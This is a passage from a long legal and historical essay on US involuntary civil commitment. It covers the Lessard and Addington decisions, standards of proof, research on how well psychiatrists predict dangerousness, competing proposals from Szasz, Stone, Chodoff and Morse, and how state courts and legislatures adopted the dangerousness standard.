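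The Bellevue records show the problem. In one certificate, doctors stated that a woman had started a fire in her apartment on the day she entered the hospital, but they gave no source. She told the lawyers' service that the fire was an accident and that she had tried to put it out with water carried in a bathroom hamper. Nobody at her hearing tried to find out which account was true. In another case, the papers alleged that a man had fought his brother with a knife that same day. The lawyer asked only whether he had assaulted anyone on the ward, and the psychiatrist answered "no".

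A strict rule can also keep out evidence that is true and important. If a nurse is off duty or a frightened father refuses to come to court, the judge may never hear about a real attack. Psychiatrists also rely on other people's reports to make a diagnosis and would struggle without them. Modern evidence law often lets experts base their opinions on such reports. This weakens Sprecher's rule, because a judge who could not accept a relative's story as proof may still hear an opinion that depends on it.

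### Looking for somewhere other than the hospital

Seraphim ignored Lessard's offer to accept treatment as an outpatient. Sprecher responded by imposing a duty to investigate less restrictive alternatives, which he drew partly from *Lake v. Cameron* (1966). Catherine Lake was an elderly woman with dementia whom police had found wandering in Washington. She was not a danger to others, but she could not safely look after herself. A federal appeals court told the lower court to find out whether she could live outside a mental hospital. It held that the state had to "bear the burden of exploration", since a confused patient could hardly do it herself.

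The *Lake* judges had based that duty on a District of Columbia statute, but Sprecher based it on the Constitution, citing *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960). In that case, the Supreme Court had said that a government with a legitimate aim must not pursue it by broadly stifling personal liberty when a narrower method would work.

A duty to look for alternatives to hospitalization does not ensure that any exist. When Lake's case returned to the lower court, the judge found no suitable alternative, and she stayed in the hospital. Under *Lessard*, an official who truthfully reports that the county has no day program or nursing home place has met the requirement. The rule helps most when a good alternative exists but nobody has considered it, as may have happened to Lessard. The Supreme Court has not made this search a constitutional requirement for civil commitment.

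### Proof beyond a reasonable doubt

Wisconsin juries could commit a person if they thought it more likely than not that he met the test. Sprecher compared commitment with deportation, for which the Supreme Court already required "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence". A deported person can still marry, work, sign contracts and live with his family, and Sprecher thought that a patient in a Wisconsin hospital lost more. He therefore rejected that preponderance standard and relied on *Winship* to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the one for deportation.

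In a Maryland case the year before, Judge Simon Sobeloff had proposed a compromise, with one standard of proof for past events and a lower one for predictions. The state would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a man had attacked his brother, for example, but would need only clear and convincing evidence that he was still dangerous. Sprecher cited this idea but applied the higher standard to everything. In *In re Ballay* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

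### *Addington v. Texas*

The U.S. Supreme Court set the constitutional minimum standard of proof for civil commitment in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Between 1969 and 1975, Texas had committed Frank Addington temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening to assault his mother, and she petitioned to have him committed indefinitely again.

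Addington's jury trial lasted six days. The state's witnesses described serious delusions, threats against his parents, assaults in hospitals and damage to property. Two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous to himself and others, and that he needed a closed ward because he had refused outpatient treatment and escaped from hospitals. Addington did not dispute the facts and admitted that he was mentally ill. He argued only that there was no good basis for calling him dangerous.

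The judge told the jurors to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and they found against Addington. He appealed, asking for the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that even a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for all eight justices who took part. He reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the two sides share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes almost all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Burger thought a wrongly committed person lost much more than the state would lose from a mistake, so he rejected the preponderance standard, which would divide the risk about equally. He was also concerned that under that standard a jury might commit someone for a few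 episodes of odd behavior.

Burger gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The state was not punishing the patient. Doctors, relatives and friends would have continuing chances to notice and correct a wrong commitment. A seriously ill person who went free without treatment could still suffer, and was "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". A criminal jury usually has to decide whether someone did a particular act, while a commitment jury must decide what the facts mean, with help from psychiatrists whose diagnoses are uncertain. Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

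The Court therefore required clear and convincing evidence and left states free to demand more. Burger counted 25 states that already used some version of this middle standard.

### An example of what a higher standard costs

Suppose that 100 people face commitment and that judges can accurately estimate how likely each one is to meet the legal test. In this invented example, the likelihood is 95 percent for 40 people, 80 percent for 30, 60 percent for 20 and 20 percent for 10, so 76 of the 100 meet the test. Courts do not normally define standards of proof as percentages, but suppose that clear and convincing evidence means at least 75 percent and proof beyond a reasonable doubt means at least 90 percent.

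| Standard | People confined | Wrongly confined | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (over 50%) | 90 | 16 | 2 |
| Clear and convincing (75%) | 70 | 8 | 14 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (90%) | 40 | 2 | 38 |

The lowest standard produces the fewest mistakes in total, 18 compared with 22 for the second and 40 for the third. The case for a higher standard depends on wrongful confinement being worse than wrongful release. Moving from the first standard to the second prevents 8 wrongful confinements and adds 12 wrongful releases, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful confinement is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful release. Moving from the second to the third prevents 6 more wrongful confinements and adds 24 more wrongful releases, so a wrongful confinement would have to be more than four times as bad.

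Burger's choice makes sense if he thought wrongful confinement was somewhat worse than wrongful release, but not many times worse. His claim that doctors and relatives will correct mistakes is less convincing, because they are often the people who asked for the commitment. Addington's mother asked for his, and Donaldson spent fourteen and a half years in a Florida hospital after his father had him committed.

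His claim that the criminal standard might be impossible to meet is also questionable. He listed eight states whose statutes already required it, including Wisconsin, and courts in several other places had adopted it. He cited no evidence that those states had stopped committing sick people. He suggested that Mississippi and Texas, the only two states that accepted a preponderance, did so because they believed the standards produced similar results, and he admitted that no study had compared how juries apply all three standards. If the results are similar, the criminal standard does little to hinder the state or to help patients.

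Sobeloff's compromise would have answered part of Burger's objection, since a jury can decide whether an attack happened without psychiatric theory, but it would not have helped Addington, who admitted the attacks.

In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a lower standard for defendants acquitted by reason of insanity. The state can commit a defendant indefinitely on that basis if he has proved his insanity by a preponderance of the evidence. The justices reasoned that a court had already found beyond a reasonable doubt that he committed a criminal act, which was evidence that he was dangerous. California still requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for conservatorships, because *Roulet* rests on the California constitution. Wisconsin has since lowered its standard to clear and convincing evidence.

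## Can danger be predicted, and what could replace it as the test?

A standard of proof sets how sure a court must be, but the reformed laws also require the court to be sure about future harm, which no witness can have observed. *Lessard* required an "extreme likelihood" of immediate harm, and California's 90-day commitment requires an imminent threat. Both tests depend on a prediction, usually made by a psychiatrist.

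### One killer in a thousand

Four years before *Lessard*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, showed why such forecasts go wrong. Suppose one person in 1,000 will kill someone, and a test classifies both killers and harmless people correctly 95 percent of the time. If 100,000 people take the test, it picks out 95 of the 100 who would kill. It also wrongly picks out 5 percent of the other 99,900, or 4,995 people. A state that confined everyone the test picked out would hold 5,090 people, and fewer than 2 percent of them would have killed anyone.

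The 4,995 are false positives, harmless people whom the test marks as dangerous. The share of a group who will do the harm is called the base rate. When the base rate is very low, even an excellent test produces mostly false positives, because harmless people far outnumber dangerous ones. The table shows results for the same test on 100,000 people from groups with different base rates.

| Share who would kill | Killers confined | Harmless people confined | Killers as a share of those confined |
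|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 475 | 4,975 | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

The second row matches another example from Livermore and colleagues, who assumed for the sake of argument that people with paranoia kill five times as often as everyone else. They knew of no data showing that paranoid people committed more crime. At the assumed rate, a state that confined everyone with paranoia without testing them would hold 199 harmless people for each killer.

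The base rate in an ordinary commitment court is higher than these numbers assume, which makes the forecast easier. Courts do not screen the whole population, and most of the people they see are there because somebody was already worried about them. The law also covers assaults and other serious harm, which are much more common than killing. But no psychiatrist in 1968 had a test that was right 95 percent of the time.

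Like Sprecher, Livermore and colleagues objected that the law used forecasts against only the mentally ill, although researchers could already identify other groups in which 50 to 80 percent would soon commit crimes or delinquent acts. One possible defense is that sane people are left free because they are expected to choose responsibly, whereas a mentally ill person would not be held responsible for a crime anyway. But many mentally ill people are legally responsible for what they do, so this defense would cover only those likely to commit a crime for which a court would excuse them, which is even harder to predict.

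They still thought danger could sometimes justify confinement, depending on how likely and serious the harm was and whether treatment could reduce the risk. In one example, a man believes his wife is poisoning him and calmly says he will have to kill her. If the chance that he will do it is 80 percent and his illness is untreatable, the state may confine him, provided it would confine a sane person at the same odds. At 40 percent, they doubted the state could hold him for life, but a year in the hospital might be justified if it cut the risk to 10 percent. They would not confine a man who was 80 percent likely to expose himself indecently unless a cure was quick and certain. This approach lets a judge consider more factors than Sprecher's single threshold does, but the judge must also know the probability of harm.

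### The Baxstrom patients

A hospital that confines someone as dangerous rarely finds out what he would have done outside. Two court rulings gave researchers a chance to study this.

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence ended in 1961, but New York kept him at Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill prisoners. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had denied him equal protection. New York then moved nearly 1,000 patients like him to ordinary mental hospitals. Because the ruling forced the move, doctors had not picked out the safest patients for it.

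The sociologist Henry Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed 967 patients for four and a half years. According to Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, New York had considered these patients among its most dangerous, and they had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Only 20 percent assaulted anyone during the follow-up, even counting attacks that may have caused no injury. Only 24 of the 967 returned to a secure hospital.

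The two researchers then studied a sample of 98 patients who had left the hospital to live in the community. Police arrested 20 of them, but half of the resulting convictions were for drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. When the researchers counted violent acts instead of arrests, they found 14 violent patients. Police had arrested seven of them, and the other seven had returned to the hospital after violent acts that never led to an arrest.

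Age and criminal history separated the violent patients from the rest fairly well. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and had more serious criminal records, 11 were violent, compared with three of the other 62. But a forecaster who called all 36 dangerous would have been wrong about 28 patients, 25 of them harmless and three violent, while one who called nobody dangerous would have been wrong about only 14. The first forecaster would still do better if failing to stop a violent patient were more than about 2.3 times as bad as confining a harmless one, because holding the 36 would have stopped 11 violent patients and confined 25 harmless ones.

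The Baxstrom results are weaker evidence against psychiatrists' ability to predict violence than they appear. New York's test for keeping prisoners after their sentences was whether they were still mentally ill, so many patients probably stayed without anyone making a fresh forecast of violence. By 1966 they were mostly middle-aged, and people become less violent with age. They were also moved to other hospitals, where staff could still supervise and treat them and decided who was ready to go home. The results cannot show what a 25-year-old patient would have done if New York had released him on the day he arrived, but they do show that the state was still holding hundreds of people as dangerous long after most of them had stopped being so, if they ever were. California's time limits address this problem directly.

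### The Dixon patients

In 1971 a federal court ruled in *Dixon* that Pennsylvania had unconstitutionally committed patients to its maximum-security hospital for the criminally insane. In *The Criminally Insane*, Thornberry and Jacoby used hospital and police records and interviews to follow 586 patients who left because of the ruling. The hospital had not declared them cured. Later summaries of the study report that about 14 percent injured someone in the next four years.

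The violence rate was again low in a second state and a second group of patients. But many of these patients were also middle-aged and had spent years in the institution, so the study has the same main limitation as the Baxstrom study.

### When psychiatrists made the forecast

Steadman and Cocozza came closer to testing psychiatrists' own judgment by studying New Yorkers who were charged with felonies but too ill to stand trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists rated each defendant as dangerous or not, and the researchers followed both groups for three years. The defendants averaged 31 years old, so age does not explain the results as easily.

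Steadman reports that police later arrested 14 percent of the released defendants rated dangerous (13 of 96) for violent crimes, compared with 16 percent of those rated not dangerous (11 of 70). The psychiatrists did slightly better at predicting behavior in the hospital, where 42 percent of those rated dangerous and 36 percent of the others assaulted someone during their first stay. None of the differences was statistically significant.

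The groups were so small that the study could have missed some real skill among the psychiatrists. The hospitals also treated both groups before releasing anyone, which may have changed the patients whom the psychiatrists had judged correctly. Even so, if the ratings had been as accurate as the law assumed, the two groups would have looked very different.

In a well-known study, Harry Kozol's team examined mostly convicted sex offenders at Bridgewater, Massachusetts. Of those the team recommended for release, 8 percent committed another violent offense, compared with 34.7 percent of the 49 whom courts released against its advice. Steadman objects that the team did not allow for how long each person had been free to offend. Among treated patients, those released against advice had been out about 13 months longer. The team's forecasts may have had some value, but the figures exaggerate it,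 and nearly two-thirds of the people it considered dangerous committed no known violent offense.

### From coin flips to "two out of three"

Bruce Ennis, the civil liberties lawyer whom Sprecher had quoted in *Lessard*, used this kind of research to argue about what evidence courts should accept from psychiatrists. In *Psychiatry and the Presumption of Expertise*, Ennis and Litwack (1974) compared psychiatric opinion in court to flipping coins. They asked whether two psychiatrists who saw the same patient would agree, and whether their judgments were correct. They thought psychiatrists' record on both was so poor that courts should let them describe what a patient had said and done, but not give expert opinions on whether to commit him.

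They applied the same criticism to psychiatrists' judgments about who needed treatment and what the hospital would do for them. If they were right, a court could not avoid the problem by returning to a need-for-treatment standard.

The comparison with a coin fits the New York defendants quite well, since the "dangerous" label was almost useless for predicting later arrests, but it fits the Bridgewater results badly. Ennis was also willing to use figures with little evidence behind them when they helped his side. The Federalist Society quotes his claim that fewer than 5 percent of mental hospital patients were dangerous, whereas the California legislative staff had estimated that about a quarter of mentally ill people were dangerous or potentially dangerous.

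The psychologist John Monahan's 1981 research review, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, lists past violence, age, sex, race, socioeconomic status, and alcohol or opiate abuse as the factors most closely related to violence. Mental illness did not appear to be related to violence in people with no violent history. This was a problem for commitment law, which allowed courts to predict a person's future behavior only if that person was mentally ill.

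Monahan's review became best known for its estimate that psychiatrists and psychologists were wrong in two out of three predictions of violence. In a 1982 brief quoted in Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior*, the American Psychiatric Association agreed that long-term predictions were "wrong in at least two out of three cases". The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) that psychiatrists could make such predictions in death penalty hearings.

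The figure means that of every three people the experts called dangerous, about two committed no violence that researchers could find. It does not mean that the experts would have done better by predicting the opposite, because if only one person in ten is violent overall, a group in which one in three is violent has a much higher risk than average. Some predictions that seemed wrong may also have been right, because plenty of violence never reaches a police or hospital record.

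### Where accuracy stands now

Later studies found clinicians more accurate, especially in short-term forecasts about patients they had just examined. Apperson and colleagues studied patients admitted to a hospital as dangerous to others. Of the patients clinicians expected to be assaultive, 75 percent were, compared with 12.5 percent of the rest. The legal category was a much worse predictor than the clinicians' forecasts, since patients admitted as dangerous to others were not reliably more violent than those admitted for other reasons. About 80 percent of the violent incidents happened more than 72 hours after admission, when California's first hold would already have ended.

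Researchers also studied patients held under California's extended commitment for people dangerous to others, after the legislature had lengthened it to 180 days. They compared these patients with a matched group of 31 whom hospitals had certified for 14 days as dangerous but had not kept under the longer commitment. Over one to five years, 61 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second physically assaulted someone. The hospitals and courts had picked out a more violent group, but the difference did not appear in the first year. The Act requires an imminent threat, but these commitments were better at identifying people who would be violent later.

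Many clinicians now use structured tools, which score a person on factors such as age, past violence and drug use. A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues, *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour*, combined 73 samples of such assessments, covering almost 25,000 people. For tools designed to predict violence, typically 41 percent of the people rated as higher risk went on to be violent, while 91 percent of those rated as low risk did not. These tools are better at identifying people whom a hospital can safely release than those it must hold. If a court confined everyone in the higher-risk group, most of the people it confined would not have gone on to be violent.

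The psychiatrist Louis McGarry defended his profession by asking who could predict danger any better. Steadman thinks the test should be whether the forecasts are accurate enough for the commitment laws that rely on them, and being the best available forecaster does not establish that. California's and Wisconsin's laws also leave the necessary accuracy unclear, since a judge cannot work out from words like "imminent" and "extreme likelihood" how many harmless people he may confine to stop one violent person.

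Hospitals also get misleading feedback. In 1973 and 1974, the courts in Albany, New York, dealt with four defendants whom hospitals had treated and released. Police arrested two of them for new killings, one hanged himself in jail, and the fourth shouted at a judge for 20 minutes. A local newspaper wrote that psychiatrists who could not recognize dangerous people should not hold their jobs. No newspaper reports on the harmless man who stays in the hospital, because no one sees that he would have been harmless outside it. A psychiatrist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a good reason to predict violence too often. California's protection from liability for early release weakens that incentive but does not prevent criticism in the press.

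### Waiting for an act

*Lessard* required a recent act, attempt or threat as well as a prediction of danger. Research partly supports this, because past violence is one of the best predictors of future violence. The requirement therefore narrows commitment to a group with a higher base rate of violence, where predictions of danger are more often correct. It also protects people from being committed merely because they seem strange.

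The harm falls on the victims of a first attack. In the Baxstrom sample, three of the 14 violent patients came from the group classed as safer by age and criminal record. A rule that counts only recent acts would probably miss more, because a man's worst violence may have happened years earlier. And if someone like Ray is confined because he is helpless, better forecasts of violence will not settle whether he should be.

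### Szasz and abolition

Thomas Szasz, whose ideas had influenced California's 1966 report, wanted to end involuntary commitment altogether. In *Law, Liberty, and Psychiatry* (1963) he argued that it was imprisonment under a medical name, and that the state should charge people who broke the law and leave everyone else alone. He pointed out that drunk drivers injure and kill many more people than people with paranoid delusions do, yet the state did not send drunk drivers to mental hospitals as a precaution. He also thought people had a right to kill themselves, so danger to oneself gave the state no reason to intervene.

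Abolition would end both the need for commitment forecasts and the inequality that troubled Livermore and colleagues. But they did not accept Szasz's argument that functional mental disorders are not really diseases. They thought the case for or against commitment should not depend on the meaning of "disease". In their view, a court needs to know whether the person can think rationally about his condition, how he is likely to do with and without treatment, and how likely he is to do serious harm.

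This is a good answer to Szasz. A woman who has stopped eating because voices told her to is in the same trouble whatever we call her condition, and her refusal of help may not reflect what she would want if the voices stopped. The criminal law cannot help her because she has committed no crime. Szasz would let her refuse, as he would anyone else. That is consistent, but it assumes that what a person says now always deserves the same respect, whatever led them to say it.

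### Stone's five conditions

Other critics of the danger test wanted to make need for treatment the test again, but with limits. According to Hoffman, two psychiatrists argued at the American Psychiatric Association's 1974 meeting that a patient's right to treatment might temporarily override his right to remain free. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught at Harvard Law School, made the most careful proposal. His *Mental Health and Law: A System in Transition* (1975) would have taken danger out of civil commitment and left dangerous people to the criminal law. The state could commit someone only if five conditions held.

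The person must have a severe mental illness that doctors can diagnose reliably. This requirement excludes people who are merely eccentric, such as the San Francisco man in one of Livermore and colleagues' examples who spends his time shadow boxing in public. It depends on psychiatrists agreeing on diagnoses, and Ennis and Litwack doubted that they did.

The person must also face major distress in the near future without treatment. A man who believes he is a king and enjoys it might stay free, however ill he is. Judges would still have to predict distress, but this is often easier than predicting violence because the distress has usually begun.

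Effective treatment must be available. This requirement would have freed Kenneth Donaldson, whose Florida hospital hardly treated him. It also rules out committing the man in Livermore and colleagues' seventh case, who has had schizophrenia for years, lives quietly on his savings, and has little chance of recovery in a state hospital. Under the old need-for-treatment laws, a person could be committed for care that the hospital did not provide or that nobody knew how to give.

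The illness must impair the person's ability to decide about treatment. The 1974 law review note *Civil Commitment* quotes a count of 12 states that already required this when they committed someone because of a need for care rather than danger. Sprecher also mentioned it in *Lessard* but left it out of his holding.

Finally, the treatment must be one that a reasonable person would accept, given its benefits and risks. Under this condition, a court might approve a few weeks of medication but refuse a lobotomy, even if the surgeon promised the same relief.

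Stone thought that a patient committed under these rules would thank the doctors after recovering, so people call his proposal the "thank-you" test. It would probably let a court commit Ray if treatment was likely to help him and he refused it because he feared poison. It would not have let a court commit Alberta Lessard, who had offered to get treatment outside the hospital. Seraphim could have claimed that she was ill and needed care, but he would have had trouble claiming that she was unable to accept it.

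### Chodoff and Morse

Paul Chodoff, a psychiatrist in Washington, defended commitment more broadly in *The Case for Involuntary Hospitalization of the Mentally Ill* (1976). He described severely ill people who had not threatened anyone but were plainly suffering or ruining their lives. He thought the law should let doctors commit such people if they were mentally ill, the illness seriously disrupted their lives and judgment, and they needed treatment. He admitted that psychiatrists had abused their power, but wanted a more self-critical profession to keep this power, subject to outside checks.

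Chodoff was right that a test of physical danger misses much of the harm that mental illness does. A manic man can lose his job, his savings and his marriage in a month without hitting anyone. But judges applying the old laws had also believed they were helping, and Chodoff's criteria leave much of the decision to a doctor's view of how people should live. Livermore and colleagues had already considered a man who squanders his savings during a manic episode, and noted that people call him "crazy" but would never pass a law against unreasonable purchases.

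In *A Preference for Liberty* (1982), the law professor Stephen Morse answered supporters of commitment by arguing that mentally ill people, as a group, do not differ enough from everyone else in their capacity to make decisions to justify different treatment under the law. Someone may refuse to enter a hospital for strange reasons and still be capable of making that decision. Morse accepted that confining a few people might be justified in theory. But he thought that courts and doctors would never manage to confine only those few, and that the state should spend its money on services people would accept voluntarily.

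Morse's argument has the same structure as the base-rate example. Commitment would help only a small share of the people a loose standard would reach, and officials cannot identify them reliably enough. The strength of the argument depends on how many mistakes officials make. It is strong when hearings last four minutes and include no testimony. With a short time limit, a good lawyer and a real inquiry into the person's ability to decide, a court would make fewer mistakes, and abolition would leave more people without help they would later have wanted. Morse also has to assume that voluntary services exist and that very ill people will use them.

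*Is the Need for Treatment Constitutionally Acceptable as a Basis for Civil Commitment?* (1984) describes "an outcry against dangerousness-oriented standards" and the start of a return to the need-for-treatment standard.

### Whether later gratitude can justify force

Stone's test is appealing because if a patient comes to approve of his commitment, it is hard to say that the doctors simply imposed their own values on him. Livermore and colleagues had earlier complained that helping people against their will rests on an "unverifiable assumption" that they would choose to be different if they saw themselves as others do. Stone's test seems to offer a way to check that assumption by asking patients afterwards.

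But the judge must predict that the patient will be grateful before anyone can ask him, so Stone replaces a forecast of violence with a forecast of approval. Gratitude is easier to predict because it is much more common than homicide. Hospitals can also find out when they are wrong by asking the people they confined, whereas nobody can observe whether a confined man would have attacked someone.

The evidence so far is mixed. William Gardner and colleagues interviewed patients soon after admission and again after discharge for *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999). Of 64 who at first said they did not need hospitalization, 33 later said they had needed it. But patients who had felt coerced generally still felt coerced, and did not become more positive about their stay. In England, Stefan Priebe and colleagues reported in 2009 that 40 percent of the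 involuntary patients they reached after a year thought their admission had been justified. Both groups included people who did not meet Stone's conditions, so these figures do not show how well his test would work, but they do show that a hospital cannot assume most of its unwilling patients will later be grateful.

A patient's thanks can also be insincere. If he knows that the staff regard gratitude as a sign of recovery, he has a strong reason to express it. Livermore and colleagues quote the writer C. S. Lewis, who imagined a captive of therapists held until he has "grown wise enough to cheat them with apparent success". If the staff also treat the patient's anger as a symptom, nothing he says can count against them. Interviewers who do not work for the hospital, and who wait until the patient is free, can reduce this problem.

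A patient's gratitude after forced treatment, even if sincere, may not settle whether the treatment was justified. In Livermore and colleagues' eighth case, a law professor becomes depressed and refuses electroshock treatment, which would probably restore him. Years earlier, when he was well, he had told his students that he would never want it. Suppose doctors force it on him, he recovers, and he thanks them. His thanks show that he is glad of the result, but he rejected the method when his mind was clear. He could still have had a right to refuse it, just as someone who is glad that his private letters were read, because it led to good news, could still have had a right to keep them private.

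In the ninth case, by contrast, a severely depressed woman weeps all day and refuses the same treatment because she believes nothing can make her worthy. If she recovers and says she had not been able to think, her thanks support what the doctors believed at the time. But the treatment was justified, if at all, because her illness had taken over the decision, and that would have been true even if she had never thanked anyone. Livermore and colleagues hesitated even here, because they expected officials to treat every refusal of desirable treatment as proof that the patient lacked insight.

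Their worry applies to Stone's fourth condition. A court can guard against it by requiring evidence, other than the refusal itself, that the person cannot understand or use the relevant facts. In 1983 Stone and the lawyer Clifford Stromberg published a model commitment law. It required the state to show that a person lacked the capacity to make an informed decision about treatment. It also restored danger as a ground for commitment and added a new one, the likelihood that the person would substantially deteriorate.

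## How the standard spread through courts and legislatures

*Lessard* bound only Wisconsin officials, and the LPS Act applied only in California. Their rules spread partly through lawsuits modeled on *Lessard* and partly through legislatures, some of which rewrote their commitment laws because a court had just struck down the old ones.

### One patient against a whole state's law

Many patients sued under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. According to Open Oregon's *Legal Limits on Civil Commitment*, Congress passed it in 1871 so that Black Southerners could bring such claims in federal court instead of state courts, where the Ku Klux Klan had influence. A century later, it let patients avoid state judges, who had usually rejected their claims because commitment was "civil".

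Patients usually brought class actions on behalf of everyone the state was holding or might hold. A hospital could end an individual suit by releasing the plaintiff. A Honolulu hospital released Sharon Suzuki during her suit, which ended her claim for release, but the challenge to Hawaii's law continued for the rest of the class.

Until Congress changed the rule in 1976, three-judge panels heard suits to block state statutes, as one did in *Lessard*, and the losing side could appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The panels listed findings, deadlines and safeguards, which made their opinions easy to borrow from. The Alabama and Nebraska panels even described *Jackson v. Indiana* in the same words.

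### Michigan, Alabama and Nebraska

In *Bell ex rel. Rubin v. Wayne County General Hospital* (1974), a federal panel in Michigan heard the claims of Annette Bell and Gloria Dalimonte. Officials had repeatedly held both women for long periods on temporary orders, although no court had ever made a final finding that either was mentally ill. Doctors gave Bell drugs and Dalimonte electroshock against their will. State law defined mental illness to include "every species of insanity". The judges pointed out that a court could commit someone for being too conscientious, because psychiatry's diagnostic manual listed a disorder marked by excessive concern with conformity.

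The judges ruled that Michigan could commit only a person whose illness made him an "imminent threat of physical harm" to himself or others. They did not order the state to stop using its statute, because the legislature and the state's highest court were already writing new rules. Michigan adopted a new mental health code later that year.

Jean Lynch's case shows how little Alabama required to commit someone. On November 2, 1973, her daughter swore out a warrant saying that nobody could control Lynch. The same day, while Lynch was in the county jail without a lawyer, a jury of six found her "sufficiently defective mentally" to go to a hospital. She was still a patient thirteen months later, when three federal judges decided *Lynch v. Baxley* (1974).

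The Alabama judges required "a real and present threat of substantial harm" and, citing *Lessard*, a recent overt act, attempt or threat. But they counted serious self-neglect as danger to oneself if the person was incompetent to decide about treatment. Alabama could then commit Ray, who fears poisoned food, if he was starving and his illness had left him unable to make that decision. The judges were stricter than Sprecher about people who endangered only themselves, requiring the state to prove that illness had left them unable to weigh freedom against hospitalization. Carol's overdose would not be enough without that proof.

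The overt-act requirement is hard to apply to self-neglect, since a person who stops eating has not obviously attempted or threatened anything. The requirement nonetheless outlasted *Lynch*, which a federal appeals court reversed in 1981 on other grounds. *Involuntary Commitments*, a guide from Marshall County, Alabama, still lists a recent overt act among the things a petitioner must prove. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals (1995) treated the requirement as the deciding issue when a hospital wanted to keep Gilbert Robinson for up to another year. A patient like Robinson, who is already on a ward, may have had little opportunity to harm anyone, so the absence of an act is weaker evidence about him than it would be about someone living at home.

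In Nebraska, police took Stanley Rosenfield to a hospital in May 1975 after he waltzed around a motel in a bathing suit and insulted the guests. The hospital kept him in a locked room with leather restraints for about a week. A county board then committed him for up to 60 days at a hearing he did not know about or attend. In *Doremus v. Farrell* (1975), a panel of federal judges required that commitment be based on a serious threat of substantial harm, shown by a recent overt act or threat. As in the Alabama ruling, the standard also covered people who could not care for themselves. The judges worried that a law based only on illness and need for treatment would let the state confine "persons deemed socially undesirable" and make them conform.

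None of these panels adopted Sprecher's "extreme likelihood" test, and the Nebraska judges thought proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too strict a standard for psychiatry. The panels kept the requirement of danger but relaxed many of the accompanying requirements.

Nebraska's legislature passed a new commitment act in 1976, according to the opinion in Henry Kraemer's later appeal (Leagle). In a recorded Nebraska Legislature debate, a supporter of holding people for seven days without a hearing stressed that the bill did not change the commitment standard. The new standard also gave patients a specific requirement to dispute. In the Nebraska Supreme Court case *In Re Interest of Blythman* (1981), Theodore Blythman argued that the state had too little evidence of recent violent acts or threats.

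### Hawaii and imminent danger

In 1967, the year California passed the LPS Act, Hawaii moved in the opposite direction. Its legislature voted almost unanimously to replace the "legal model" of commitment with a "medical model". Chief Judge Samuel King recounted this history in *Suzuki v. Quisenberry*, where he struck down most of the law in March 1976. The legislature amended it in April, the plaintiffs sued again, and King found parts of the new version unconstitutional in *Suzuki v. Alba* (1977).

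The state appealed, and in *Suzuki v. Yuen* (1980) the Ninth Circuit agreed with King that Hawaii could not commit someone for endangering just any property, however minor. The court observed that the statute would let the state commit a man who threatened to shoot a trespassing dog. It left open whether a threat to more important property might be enough. It also held that danger to oneself or others had to be imminent. Because this was a federal appeals court ruling, trial judges in several western states had to take it seriously.

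They agreed with King, who had taken the imminence requirement from *Lessard*, but gave no reasons of their own. The rest of their discussion dealt with the wording of the statute, which required imminence for danger to property but not for danger to people. Hawaii's lawyers had conceded that the danger must be imminent. In Michigan, the state had conceded that it had no interest in committing people who endangered neither themselves nor the public. The judges in both cases therefore decided an important constitutional question without hearing anyone defend a broader power to commit people, which makes their rulings weaker evidence that the Constitution forbids it.

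### Where *Lessard* failed to persuade

In *United States ex rel. Mathew v. Nelson*, a federal court in Illinois accepted danger as the ground for commitment but refused to require a recent act as proof (discussed in Hollahan, *Mental Health*, 1976). The court repeated this position in its 1978 opinion. Illinois law allowed the commitment of a mentally ill person who could reasonably be expected to injure himself or others, or who was unable to look after himself.

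Under the Illinois rule, a judge could commit a man whose delusions were becoming more violent before he had hurt or threatened anyone, and could also commit a harmless man whose delusions frightened his doctors. The rule can prevent some first attacks, but only by relying more heavily on psychiatric forecasts.

### What the legislatures chose

Massachusetts rewrote its law in 1970, two years before *Lessard*, so the decision cannot explain the whole movement. Washington adopted a series of timed detentions much like California's in 1973, and Wisconsin revised its statute in 1976.

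| State and year | How soon the harm must be | Evidence of behavior | People who cannot care for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1967 | Imminent for the 90-day commitment and the second suicide certification | Harm, an attempt or a threat at those stages | Unable to provide food, clothing or shelter |
| Massachusetts, 1970 | No time stated; "substantial risk" | Suicide threats or attempts, violence, or behavior that puts others in reasonable fear | Judgment so impaired that they cannot protect themselves and nobody in the community can do it for them |
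| Washington, 1973 | Imminent for emergency detention | Threats, attempts or harmful behavior | In danger of serious physical harm because they do not meet their essential needs |
| Wisconsin, 1976 | No time stated; "substantial probability" | Recent acts, attempts or threats | Judgment so impaired, as shown by recent conduct, that injury is likely |

All four laws covered someone like Ray, though Massachusetts could not commit him on that ground if his sister could keep him safe. Wisconsin's legislators kept the *Lessard* judges' requirement of recent behavior but left "imminent" out of the main test. They also again allowed the commitment of people whose illness impaired their judgment enough to endanger them, a group that Sprecher's test had largely excluded.

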